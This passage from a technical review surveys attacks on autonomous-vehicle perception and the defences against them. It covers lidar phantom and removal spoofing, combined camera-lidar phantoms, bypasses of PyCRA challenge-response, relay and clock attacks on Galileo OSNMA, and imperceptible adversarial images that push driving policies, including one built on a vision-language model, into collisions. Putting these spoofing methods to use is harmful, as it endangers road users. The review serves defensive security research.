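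Most successful frustum attacks still worked against the three defences tested. At least 92% worked against CARLO, and 90% worked against sequential view fusion (SVF), the redesigned network that had nearly eliminated phantoms in its original tests. Against the rebuilt Shadow-Catcher, 58% to 91% worked, depending on which of the four fusion models was attacked. Hallyburton and colleagues didn't test LIFE but expect it to fail, because its developers had already listed false points behind or very near real objects as a weakness. LIFE can estimate distance with its two cameras, but it checks distance at only a few points. A stricter physical check might test whether the lidar could detect a surface behind a solid car, though it would have to allow for beams that pass through windows.

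Tracking over time didn't solve the problem either. In one simulated case, a vehicle was following another at 25 metres a second, and the attacker gradually moved about 60 false points away from the car in front. After five frames, or one second, the tracker calculated that this car was accelerating. Adaptive cruise control would then accelerate the following vehicle towards a car that had not changed speed. In another case, 10 false clusters over two seconds mimicked a car accelerating towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second.

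The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers placed a laser behind a real car and moved false points nearer and farther in the readings of an older lidar, the VLP-16. The spoofer and the victim were stationary. The tests with many attacks and the tracking tests used altered recordings.

### Matching false evidence in two sensors

In the frustum attack, the camera evidence comes from a real car. To create a phantom in an empty lane, an attacker has to falsify the camera evidence too. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes doing this with an infrared projector that makes the camera record an object and a spoofer that adds lidar points at the same place. The attacker would need to estimate how the camera and lidar are positioned relative to each other. The two signals would also have to arrive within the same fusion cycle, which lasts about a tenth of a second for a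 lidar that takes ten frames a second, and stay aligned as the vehicle moves.

Khan and Hasan simulated the effects of these devices rather than building them. They pasted pictures of cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI images and added matching clusters of points to the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detection system reported 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians, and was less confident about the pedestrians. The experiment therefore tests what happens after both sensors have been deceived, but not how often an attacker could deceive them together on a real street.

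It also leaves some doubt about the camera's role. Khan and Hasan describe their target as a fusion system built on PointPillars, but Hallyburton and colleagues list PointPillars as a lidar-only detector. Such a detector can report a car from convincing lidar points whatever the image shows. Measuring the false image's contribution would require repeating the attack with the same lidar points and an unaltered image. The basic threat doesn't depend on the result, however, because a cross-sensor check can't find a conflict when both sensors report the same false object.

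### What recent detectors accept

Much of the research on lidar spoofing used detectors that are now several years old. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026 on altered recordings from Waymo's public driving data. The nine detectors are ordinary object detectors without a separate check for spoofing. The benchmark contains more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives and alternates between clean periods and attacks that last 32 frames, or about three seconds.

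For the injection tests, Zhang, Panse and colleagues copied the points of real vehicles into other scenes, adjusting them for what the lidar could detect from its position. Some of these phantom vehicles kept a constant distance from the moving vehicle, while others stayed in one place on the street, like parked cars. For the removal tests, they deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector aimed at a real vehicle, based on success rates that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues had measured with a physical laser. The table shows results for five of the detectors, with stationary phantoms.

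| Detector | Lidar frames used | Reported a phantom of 100–200 points | Reported a phantom of 500–1,000 points | Missed a real vehicle, 20-degree removal | Missed a real vehicle, 60-degree removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 16% | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, with camera | 1 | 20% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 18% | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 23% | 54% | 99% | 54% |
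| PTT | 32 | 21% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Across all nine detectors, between 32% and 54% of the largest stationary phantoms succeeded. The wider removal attack worked less well because it deleted a smaller share of the points in its sector.

The results for LoGoNet show that adding a camera doesn't guarantee protection. ATLAS changes only the lidar data, so the camera images contained no evidence of the phantoms, yet LoGoNet detected them slightly more often than CenterPoint did. Even with 100 to 200 points, the attack's success rate was well above the 5% that Hallyburton and colleagues found for most of their fusion models, though the studies aren't directly comparable because they used different datasets and phantoms. A fusion model will reject a lidar phantom only if it has learned to give enough weight to the lack of camera evidence.

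Using more frames made detectors better at finding hidden vehicles but worse at rejecting phantoms. In the clearest comparison, the four-frame version of CenterPoint missed fewer real vehicles than the single-frame version but reported 45% of the largest phantoms, compared with 32%. These detectors use earlier frames to add detail and don't check whether the new frame is plausible. In one removal test, the four-frame version missed the target about 90% of the time when all four frames were under attack, and about 15% of the time when only the latest frame was clean.

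Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method contributes to the problem. To give detectors more examples, engineers copy objects from one lidar scene and paste them into another, often without checking whether the lidar could detect them there. This resembles point injection, so a detector may learn to accept objects in physically impossible places.

Their evidence for this is indirect. They added a memory of the expected scene to one detector, before the stage that looks for objects. This made removal attacks less successful in every test but injection attacks more successful in five of six, which suggests that a lack of memory wasn't the main cause. Retraining the detectors without pasted objects would test the explanation more directly.

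The success rates also depend on a strict scoring rule, which counts a phantom as detected only if the detector's box closely overlaps the intended one. If the box is slightly out of place, the attack counts as a failure, although a vehicle might still brake for the phantom. The rule can also make removal attacks look more successful, because a real car with a poorly placed box counts as missed.

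### How many false sensors a vehicle can tolerate

Adding sensors helps only while enough of them remain accurate. Suppose an attacker can falsify any q of a vehicle's sensors without the vehicle knowing which. Take two possible states of the street, such as an obstacle at 20 metres and an obstacle at 5 metres. If the true readings for these states differ in no more than 2q sensors, the attacker can make the states indistinguishable by splitting the differing sensors into two groups of at most q. In the first state, the attacker changes one group's readings to match the second state. In the second state, the attacker changes the other group's readings to match the first, so both states produce the same set of readings.

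The vehicle can therefore be sure of recovering the true state only if every pair of different states produces different readings in more than 2q sensors. Since there are only p sensors, this requires

2q < p,

so the attacker must control fewer than half of them. Fawzi and colleagues established this limit in 2014 for linear systems, in work on secure state estimation, which tries to recover a system's true state when some sensors are false. Having fewer than half the sensors corrupted is necessary but not sufficient. The system must also be observable enough, meaning that the vehicle could still work out the state after losing any 2q of its sensors.

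Suppose a vehicle has three noise-free distance sensors and an obstacle is 20 metres away. If an attacker changes one reading to 5 metres, the vehicle receives 20, 20 and 5. Assuming that at most one reading is false, the distance must be 20 metres. If the attacker changes two readings to 5, the vehicle receives 20, 5 and 5. A real obstacle at 5 metres with one false reading would produce the same readings, and a majority vote would wrongly give 5 metres. The disagreement still shows that at least one reading is false. If the attacker changes all three readings to 5, the sensors agree and comparing them no longer reveals the attack.

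A camera, a lidar and a radar aren't interchangeable as distance sensors. To tolerate one false sensor out of three, the vehicle would need to be able to get the information it needs from any one of them alone. A single camera can't provide this because it estimates distance poorly, and the frustum attack exploits that weakness.

Counting a vehicle's sensors can also overstate its protection. One laser may be able to reach two lidars of the same model mounted side by side. For security, they should count as one sensor unless an attacker would need separate equipment to deceive each.

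### Deciding what to do when sensors disagree

When sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the cause is much more likely to be an ordinary miss than an attack. In the earlier example, the odds were still 10 to 1 that a lidar obstacle was real after the camera failed to confirm it in daylight, so the disagreement alone doesn't justify driving on.

Suppose a radar that misses 5% of real obstacles also detects nothing. If its misses are independent of the camera's, and the spoof affects only the lidar, the odds fall to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to 1. A spoof is now the more likely explanation, but there is still a one in three chance that someone is in the road. The misses may not be independent, though, since a small pedestrian may be hard for both sensors to detect. If the radar misses half of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the odds fall only to 5 to 1.

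The same reasoning applies to an alarm from a consistency check. Suppose a check flags 85% of phantoms and 10% of real objects, the limits that Cho and colleagues report for whole frames. A flag then multiplies the odds of a phantom by 8.5. The odds that the object is real fall from the original 1,000 to 1 to about 118 to 1, so the vehicle should still brake.

The rule for combining sensors also determines which attack is easier. If a vehicle brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by deceiving one sensor but has to deceive both to hide a pedestrian. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, deceiving either sensor is enough to hide a pedestrian, and the attacker has to deceive both to make the vehicle stop for a phantom obstacle. Hiding a pedestrian can kill someone, which favours the first rule, although that rule causes more unnecessary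 stops. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree would protect against both attacks when only one sensor is deceived, provided that the other two can reliably detect the pedestrian.

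## Securing the measurement and matching defences to threats

Consistency checks compare readings with one another, so they can't reject false readings that all agree. Measurement authentication adds evidence that a signal came from its supposed source or is the echo of the sensor's own emission. If a sensor can report that an apparent echo didn't come from its own pulse, the network no longer receives the same input for a phantom pedestrian as for a real one.

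### Switching a sensor off at random

An active sensor can test an echo by withholding the signal that should cause it. A wall can't reflect a pulse that the sensor never sent, so a strong return during a moment of silence must have another source. This is the idea behind PyCRA, a form of physical challenge and response that dates from 2015. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, describe an extended version. The sensor multiplies its normal emission A(t) by a random signal u(t), which is either 0 or 1:

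B(t) = u(t)A(t).

At random moments, PyCRA sets u to 0, which turns off the sensor's own signal, and the sensor measures what still arrives. An attacker who keeps transmitting is easy to detect. An attacker who monitors the sensor can stop when it goes silent, but no transmitter stops instantly, so PyCRA checks for the signal that remains during the delay.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one of the paper's examples, it took 35 milliseconds, while the attacker's signal took 2. PyCRA therefore predicts how the normal signal should fade, subtracts the prediction from the measurement, and raises an alarm if the average squared difference exceeds a threshold.

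Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on a magnetic sensor of the kind that measures wheel speed for anti-lock brakes, using a second coil to inject a false speed. At 10,000 readings a second, PyCRA reliably detected attackers who took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 readings a second, that threshold fell to 100 to 200 microseconds. The researchers estimated that any coil powerful enough for the attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to stop.

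Repeating the challenges also helps the defender detect an attack. If an attacker reacts too late in a fraction α of the challenges, the chance that K challenges expose the attack is at least 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. With α at 1%, 300 challenges give a chance of about 95%.

These calculations assume that the attacker can't stop too quickly for the sensor to notice. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) report in *Sampling Race* that they bypassed PyCRA completely, both in theory and on a medical drop counter, using a cheap microcontroller and a few simple electrical parts. A sensor that takes 10,000 readings a second has 100 microseconds between readings, and an attacker who stops within that gap may leave nothing to detect. Shin and colleagues also explain that a sensor can't use an ordinary password-style challenge, because it doesn't already know the answer it is trying to measure and because its challenge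 reaches the attacker as well as the object.

PyCRA predicts that its method will extend to radar, ultrasound and optical sensors, but lasers can switch off far faster than magnetic coils, so the wheel-sensor results are weak evidence of how well it would work on lidar. The method also assumes that the attacker hasn't tampered with the object being measured. The mirrors that created phantom cars for a lidar would pass every challenge, because they return a signal only when the lidar sends one.

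### Unpredictable and fingerprinted pulses

Newer lidars use random timing and pulse fingerprints, which are related to challenge and response. Random timing puts false points at the wrong distance, but it doesn't verify individual echoes.

A fingerprint verifies that the returning light has the same pattern as the pulse the lidar just sent. If the gap between two pulses can take 50 distinguishable values, a single guess has a 2% chance of being right. But an attacker who floods the lidar with pulses makes many guesses at once, which is how the adaptive attack by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues hid objects from fingerprinted lidars. A lidar could reject any return that contains extra pulses, but it would then lose the true echo too, so the attack would become jamming.

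Neither feature can detect an attacker who receives each pulse and immediately sends back a copy, because the copy has the right timing and fingerprint. But the resulting phantom can't appear nearer than the attacker's device, so the attacker would need to place the device close to the vehicle to create a sudden obstacle.

### Signed satellite messages

A satellite navigation receiver only listens, so it can't challenge anything, but the satellites can sign what they send. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, does this through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, describe how it works:

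1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data, which include its orbit and the time.
2. In the next 30-second block, it broadcasts a short tag computed from the data and a key that is still secret.
3. In the block after that, it releases the key, and the receiver uses the key to check the tag.

The keys form a chain in which each is computed from the next, Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁). The hash function is easy to compute, so a receiver can check a new key by hashing it back to one it already trusts. The function is impractical to reverse, so nobody can work out the next key from those already released.

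Once a key is public, anyone can use it to forge tags for the period it covered. The receiver therefore compares the time in the signal with its own clock and rejects the signal if the two differ by more than a set limit, typically 30 seconds.

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025, and all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must carry a tachograph that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). OSNMA lets a receiver identify navigation data that didn't come from Galileo, but the centre says it doesn't prevent spoofing or protect against jamming.

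A receiver calculates its position from the satellites' navigation data and the signals' arrival times, but OSNMA doesn't authenticate the arrival times. An attacker can therefore relay genuine signals with a different delay for each satellite. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) built a system that relayed signals in less than 24 milliseconds without changing their messages, and moved the calculated position by up to about 4,000 kilometres. The experiment shows that relaying is fast enough to meet OSNMA's time limit. It doesn't show that the attack deceives a receiver using OSNMA, because the receivers tested didn't check OSNMA signatures.

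An attacker can shift the calculated position by a metre or so with delays of a few nanoseconds, which the 30-second time limit can't detect.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found another weakness in receivers that set their clocks from an unprotected network source. An attacker can turn the clock back to match an old recording, or a forgery made with keys that are already public. The attacks passed authentication on two commercial and two open-source receivers that supported OSNMA. Neither attack broke the cryptography, and a clock that the attacker can't change would prevent both.

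Jamming can also make authentication fail when nobody is sending false signals. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports that researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded real jamming in eastern Estonia. Their receiver never lost the satellites completely, but authentication failed for some of them and became less available overall. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of spoofing when there is other interference.

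### Authenticating the signal itself

Galileo is adding a Signal Authentication Service (SAS) that covers the signal used to measure distance. The satellites encrypt the code in one of their signals, so an attacker can't generate it in advance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) explains that a server publishes parts of this code, encrypted with OSNMA keys that the satellites release later. A receiver records the signal, waits for the key, decrypts the code and looks for it in the recording, so it doesn't have to store any secret.

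On 16 September 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used the encrypted signals of five satellites to calculate their positions, the first time anyone had done so outside controlled tests. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* says validation will follow in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

SAS should make the attack by Motallebighomi and colleagues harder, because their system relied on public codes to separate the satellites' signals and delay each one differently. But an attacker can record all the signals together and rebroadcast them elsewhere without knowing the codes. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* calls this meaconing. The rebroadcast signals are genuine but late, and if the delay is too short for the receiver to detect with its clock, the receiver may calculate the position of the recording antenna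 instead of its own.

### Why a camera can't challenge the street

PyCRA cannot protect a camera, because a camera has no emission to switch off. Shoukry and colleagues describe passive sensors as listening devices that pass on whatever reaches them, and Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, list the restriction to active sensors as a limit of PyCRA. A camera cannot send a challenge to light sources such as the sun and street lamps, and the light that pedestrians reflect carries no signature to verify.

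A car could turn its camera into an active sensor by flickering a lamp at random and checking that the scene flickers with it. In principle this would expose an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, because the lamp would light up only the flat road. In daylight, though, the lamp would be too faint to reach far.

Even a perfect test of a signal's origin would not stop attacks that depend on what the signal depicts or how the network interprets it. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian on a board reflects the flicker of an authentication lamp just as a real pedestrian's coat would. The light is authentic and comes from the right direction, and the camera records it correctly. The same is true of a stop sign with adversarial stickers.

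### Recovering a scene from a jammed lidar

A lidar sometimes receives enough information to defeat an attack but discards it. For each direction, it records a waveform, the strength of the incoming light over time, but keeps only the strongest peak, which it converts into a distance. In a high-frequency removal attack, the strongest peak usually comes from the attacker, but the true echo is often still in the waveform.

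The paper *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes PULSAR-Net, a network that removes the attack from the lidar's full waveform before the lidar picks a peak. Many modern lidars fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so it produces the same pattern in every receiver listening at that moment, while true echoes differ because each laser hits a different surface. This difference helps PULSAR-Net label each part of the waveform as background, true echo or attack.

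The researchers trained PULSAR-Net on waveforms simulated from public driving data. With five simultaneous lasers, PULSAR-Net put 86% of the points in the attacked area within half a metre of their true distance on nuScenes, compared with 3% without a defence. Subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms, a much simpler method, recovered only 38%. With one laser at a time, PULSAR-Net still recovered 68% of the points, but a standard detector found almost nothing in the result.

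They then attacked a real lidar they had developed with a manufacturer. PULSAR-Net restored 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 kilometres an hour. It had never been trained on data from that lidar, so it seems to have learned features of attack pulses that aren't specific to one sensor.

The driving result is less certain, because the researchers had no recording of the same drives without an attack. They also didn't analyse how often PULSAR-Net creates objects that aren't there, an error that could make a vehicle brake for no reason. They tested it only against jamming, although the same clue might also reveal a phantom car.

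### What to do after an alarm

The PULSAR-Net paper cites a detector that recognises lidar jamming at least 90% of the time at cruising speed, but points out that detecting an attack doesn't make the vehicle safe, because it still has to go somewhere. The paper suggests that the vehicle slow down or drive to a secure area while the network restores what it can.

How much a vehicle should slow down depends on what its remaining sensors can detect. If it takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a, it needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop from speed v. A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can travel safely at up to about 58 kilometres an hour if its camera reliably detects pedestrians at 30 metres. If darkness reduces that distance to 15 metres, the limit falls to about 39 kilometres an hour.

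Stopping completely is reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, where the car behind may not stop. The attacker may also be trying to make the car stop.

Dropping the suspect sensor is risky because an attacker might trigger the alarm on purpose, which is usually easier than building a convincing spoof. If a false alarm makes a vehicle with three interchangeable sensors discard an accurate one, the vehicle can no longer tell which of the other two is right when they disagree. An attacker might also jam GNSS so that authentication fails, wait for the vehicle to rely on lidar, and then use a false wall to shift its position estimate.

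A safer response to an alarm is for the vehicle to stop relying on the lidar to confirm that a lane is empty, but still slow down when the lidar reports an obstacle. An attacker then couldn't use the alarm to make the vehicle ignore a pedestrian. They could still make the vehicle crawl or stop, but anyone could do the same by standing in front of it.

The vehicle also has to decide when to trust the sensor again. If it returns to normal speed as soon as the alarm ends, an attacker can switch the signal off, wait for the vehicle to accelerate, and resume the attack. A delay would help, but it would also prolong the disruption after every false alarm.

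### Which defences address which threats

In the table, "addressed" means that a defence stops the attack under its stated conditions, and "partly" means that it stops some versions or makes them harder to carry out. "Argued" means that the judgement is based on reasoning, not on a test of that defence against that threat. The other entries are based on experiments, many of them simulated, or, for certification, on a mathematical proof. A spoof counts as coherent here only if its readings also fit together over time.

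| Defence | Digital perturbation | Physical adversarial example | Adversarial sensor attack | Coherent single-sensor spoof | Coherent multi-sensor spoof | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Partly: resists changes like those in training | Partly: training can include known stickers (argued) | Partly: fewer phantoms, but more hidden cars missed | Not addressed: the network already interprets the false scene correctly (argued) | Not addressed: same reason (argued) | Not addressed: the evidence is missing (argued) |
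| Certification | Addressed: covers every change within a small radius | Not addressed: stickers exceed the radius (argued) | Not addressed: the changes are usually too large (argued) | Not addressed: a phantom is far outside the radius (argued) | Not addressed: same reason (argued) | Not addressed: too much of the input changes (argued) |
| Patch detection | Not addressed: the change covers the whole image (argued) | Partly: finds compact stickers but may remove part of the sign (argued) | Partly: compact light patterns only (argued) | Not addressed: a realistic object isn't an unusual patch (argued) | Not addressed: same reason (argued) | Not addressed: no compact area to remove (argued) |
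| Physical checks | Partly: catch wrong labels, not hidden objects | Partly: catch wrong labels, not hidden objects | Partly: catch sparse phantoms, but not most points in line with a real car | Not addressed: the false scene obeys physics (argued) | Not addressed: same reason (argued) | Partly: can recognise noise but not restore the scene (argued) |
| Temporal checks | Partly: tracking absorbs brief errors | Partly: memory resists hidden signs but prolongs false ones (argued) | Partly: catch phantoms that appear suddenly | Not addressed: the false history is plausible (argued) | Not addressed: same reason (argued) | Partly: earlier readings cover a short gap (argued) |
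| Sensor fusion | Partly: lidar can contradict an altered image (argued) | Partly: fails if one object misleads both sensors (argued) | Partly: rejects simple phantoms, but not points in line with a real car | Partly: some models accept lidar phantoms that the camera doesn't show | Not addressed: the sensors agree | Partly: other sensors keep working (argued) |
| Measurement authentication | Not addressed: the change comes after the measurement (argued) | Not addressed: the signal is genuine (argued) | Partly: fingerprints block many false pulses, but not enough | Partly: random timing disrupts phantoms, but relaying remains possible | Partly: the attacker must defeat each protected sensor, but cameras stay exposed (argued) | Partly: waveforms can restore a lidar scene, but OSNMA fails more often |
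| Safe fallback | Partly: needs another defence to raise the alarm (argued) | Partly: same condition (argued) | Partly: same condition (argued) | Partly: slowing early limits the harm from a distant phantom (argued) | Partly: same effect, but no protection against a hidden object (argued) | Partly: can prevent a crash but may strand the vehicle (argued) |

The benefit of combining two partial defences depends on whether the same attacks defeat both. If each lets through 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% still do when they fail on the same attacks. The frustum attack, which places false lidar points in line with a real car, got past most of the physical checks and fusion models that researchers tested, so a vehicle that combined those defences might gain little. Fingerprinted pulses and a camera are more likely to fail independently, because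 an attacker needs different equipment to defeat each.

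## What the distinction means for end-to-end driving and navigation

Many consistency checks inspect what one module passes to the next. CARLO needs a detector's box around an object, and PhySense needs the object's label. An end-to-end policy may produce neither, in which case false readings pass through fewer stages before they change how the vehicle drives, and engineers have fewer places to look for them.

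### From a false echo to the brakes in a modular vehicle

In the modular vehicles that Zhang, Luo and colleagues analysed, a lidar phantom has to meet several conditions before the vehicle brakes for it. The lidar detector must register the false points as an object, and the vehicle must give the lidar more weight than the camera when it combines their data. The phantom must also last for several frames, and be close to the vehicle or appear to be heading into its path.

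Researchers have seldom tested whether a false detection survives sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues list, only 4 were tested on a system that combined several sensors.

Complete driving systems also contain rules that simplified research pipelines leave out. Apollo uses its neural prediction model only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, the shape of the lane largely determines the prediction. Apollo also smooths each object's trajectory and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that the victim vehicle predicts the car will pull out, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo wouldn't predict a path for a parked car.

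But modules can also create weaknesses. In a test on recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's track, including its movement history. The new track was too short for a prediction, so the car's expected path disappeared even though the detector had reported an object there throughout. In another test, delaying the lidar data by one second made a fusion model miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The researchers present these single demonstrations as proofs of concept.

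An end-to-end policy has no separate object track for an attacker to erase, but it may also have no rule that an object must persist for several frames before the vehicle reacts. Whether removing the modules helps the attacker therefore depends on what the policy has learned to do in their place.

### What an end-to-end policy leaves open to inspection

Transfuser, a widely studied end-to-end policy, combines camera images and lidar data into a list of 512 numbers. A small network uses the list to predict waypoints, the positions the car should reach next, and a controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. None of the 512 numbers has a fixed meaning, so a safety program can't look up the nearest pedestrian's position in them.

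Interfuser, a similar policy, outputs waypoints, a map of nearby objects and information about traffic rules. A safety controller uses all three to choose the final command. The table shows what several defences would need from a policy.

| Defence | What it needs | Does it work if the policy outputs only waypoints? |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO, Shadow-Catcher | A box around each object | Only with an added detector |
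| PhySense | Each object's label and movement | Only with an added detector and tracker |
| ADoPT | Lidar points from successive frames | Yes |
| ISD-SLAM | Separate lidar and inertial estimates of movement | Yes, if the vehicle computes them |
| Checking the path for obstacles | Waypoints and a list of obstacles | Only with an added detector |
| Pulse fingerprints, signed satellite messages | The signal at the sensor | Yes |

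Engineers can restore some of the missing information with auxiliary outputs, which are extra parts of the network trained to map objects or lanes. These add little computation because they reuse the policy's internal features, but an attack that corrupts those features may corrupt both the map and the waypoints. The waypoints also don't have to agree with the map. If they run through a pedestrian that the map shows, a safety controller can detect the conflict and brake.

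A separate detector with its own sensor gives more independent evidence. If a sticker makes the policy ignore a pedestrian, a radar-based emergency braking system could still stop the car, because the sticker was designed for a camera. It would also help against a spoof that hides the pedestrian from the lidar and camera, unless the attacker also deceived the radar. Adding this system brings back part of the modular design, including the problem of what to do when the detector and the policy disagree.

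### Blurred and distorted camera images

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested Transfuser and Interfuser in closed loop in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers altered only the camera images and left the lidar and other sensors unchanged. They used three attacks:

- blur of the kind that Poltergeist produces with sound
- coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference with a camera's circuits
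- ghost objects, a digital perturbation designed on other models to make detectors report things that aren't there

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6² = 36. The table gives the scores for blur, for the larger of two sizes of ghost-object perturbation, and for the strongest interference. The simulator produced 20 frames a second, so attacking every eleventh frame means about two attacks a second.

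| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects | Every frame | 5.44 | 50 |
| Ghost objects | Every 4th | 21.6 | 35 |
| Ghost objects | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Interference | Every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
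| Interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur disabled both policies. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran 3 red lights before it got stuck about two thirds of the way along the route. Interfuser covered only 9% of the route and averaged 5 metres from the centre of its lane. Both policies still had accurate lidar data, so combining two sensors in one network didn't ensure that the network could drive when one failed.

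The other results are much less regular. Transfuser drove perfectly when interference affected every fourth frame but scored 21.6 when it affected every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important at a critical moment. Chance could also explain these results. All the tests used the same 1,130-metre route, apparently with one run per setting. The researchers acknowledge that the simulator has some randomness and that a small change in one action can alter the surrounding traffic.

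Interfuser's baseline is a particular problem. Without an attack, Interfuser committed no violations but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Under attack, it finished the route in 16 of 18 runs and scored a perfect 100 in three of those. The attacks are unlikely to have improved its driving, but they may have made it less cautious, or the unattacked run may have been unusually slow. Repeating each run with different traffic would help distinguish these explanations.

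The score also does not distinguish between very different kinds of failure. Transfuser scored 0.26 under continuous interference in a run with no recorded violations, in which the car got stuck after about 3 metres. It scored 0.13 under continuous blur in a run with 11 collisions, a far worse outcome for anyone near the car.

Interfuser's score fell less than Transfuser's in most tests. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to Interfuser's safety controller, which is plausible, but the two policies differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the controller's effect. Running Interfuser with the controller on and off would test the explanation directly.

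Heavy blur and coloured strips mostly destroy or distort evidence, and the ghost objects are a digital adversarial perturbation. None of these three attacks is a coherent multi-sensor spoof. In every case the lidar data still matched the real street, so a better policy could in principle have used it to drive safely.

### A perfect score on familiar attacks

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, called AD² like the paper, that doesn't need boxes or labels from the policy. It receives two successive frames from each of three cameras with overlapping views. One part of its network compares the camera views, and another compares the successive frames. The detector then classifies the latest images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

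The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. The test images came from a different route than the training images, so it hadn't simply memorised the street. But both sets contained the same three types of attack. A detector can do well on such a test by recognising the marks of particular attacks, without learning to check whether the cameras agree.

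Another of the paper's experiments suggests that new attacks could be harder to catch. The researchers tried a method that learns only what normal images look like and flags anything unusual. It separated blurred images from normal ones, but not images with ghost objects or interference.

A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 0.17%, with 95% confidence. At 20 frames a second, that would mean a false alarm roughly every 30 seconds.

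The researchers didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disrupt. That argument doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally. The detector also never controlled a vehicle in these tests, so the results don't show whether its alarms would have prevented any of the collisions. If an attacker spoofed all three cameras coherently, the detector would find no disagreement between the views.

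### Small changes to what a vision-language model sees

Some newer driving policies are built on vision-language models, which are trained on both images and text. In SimLingo, for example, an image encoder converts the camera picture into a form that a language model can process, and the system then outputs a trajectory. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked SimLingo and Transfuser with digital changes that are hard to see.

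The attack uses a generative network that can convert an image into a compact code and back. The attacker makes small changes to the code and to the decoding process. A search adjusts these changes to disturb the policy's internal features as much as possible, giving extra weight to the road and to areas the policy attends to. The attacker needs the gradients of the policy's image-processing part but no access to the part that plans the route.

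On stored images, the attack succeeded against SimLingo 87% of the time in daylight and 86% at night. An attack counted as successful if the predicted trajectory led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. Zeng and colleagues then let SimLingo drive ten simulated routes and attacked one frame in every ten. The table compares their method with four others.

| Attack | Route completed | Routes on which the car got stuck | Off-road rate | Collisions per route |
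|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 17.29% | 60% | 40.06% | 1.5 |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 23.12% | 70% | 16.26% | 2.4 |
| Goodfellow's single-step attack | 42.33% | 70% | 14.97% | 2.7 |
| DiffAttack | 5.14% | 70% | 18.63% | 0.6 |
| NCF, which alters colours | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The colour attack reduced route completion the most, but only because the car never set off. The single-step attack let the car travel farthest and caused the most collisions. Zeng and colleagues make the same point about their own results and argue that forcing a car off the road is more dangerous than making it freeze.

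The claim that the attack transfers well between policies is only partly true. Images designed to fool SimLingo fooled Transfuser just 12.82% of the time. Images designed to fool Transfuser fooled SimLingo 46.68% of the time, but all five competing methods scored between 45% and 51%. Since such different methods did about equally well, SimLingo may be reacting badly to any unfamiliar change. Adding random noise of a similar size would test this, but the comparison doesn't include it.

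The attack would also be hard to carry out on a street. Altering one image takes about 6.7 seconds on a powerful graphics card, and in that time a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 93 metres. The attacker would need digital access to the camera images as well. Zeng and colleagues suggest printing the patterns in advance and placing them on billboards or traffic lights, but they didn't test whether the patterns would still work as the view changes.

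The language model couldn't correct these errors because the attack had already changed the image features it received. Training the image encoder to resist such attacks might help, but not against a convincing fake pedestrian.

### Altered pixels and projected lanes on a small vehicle

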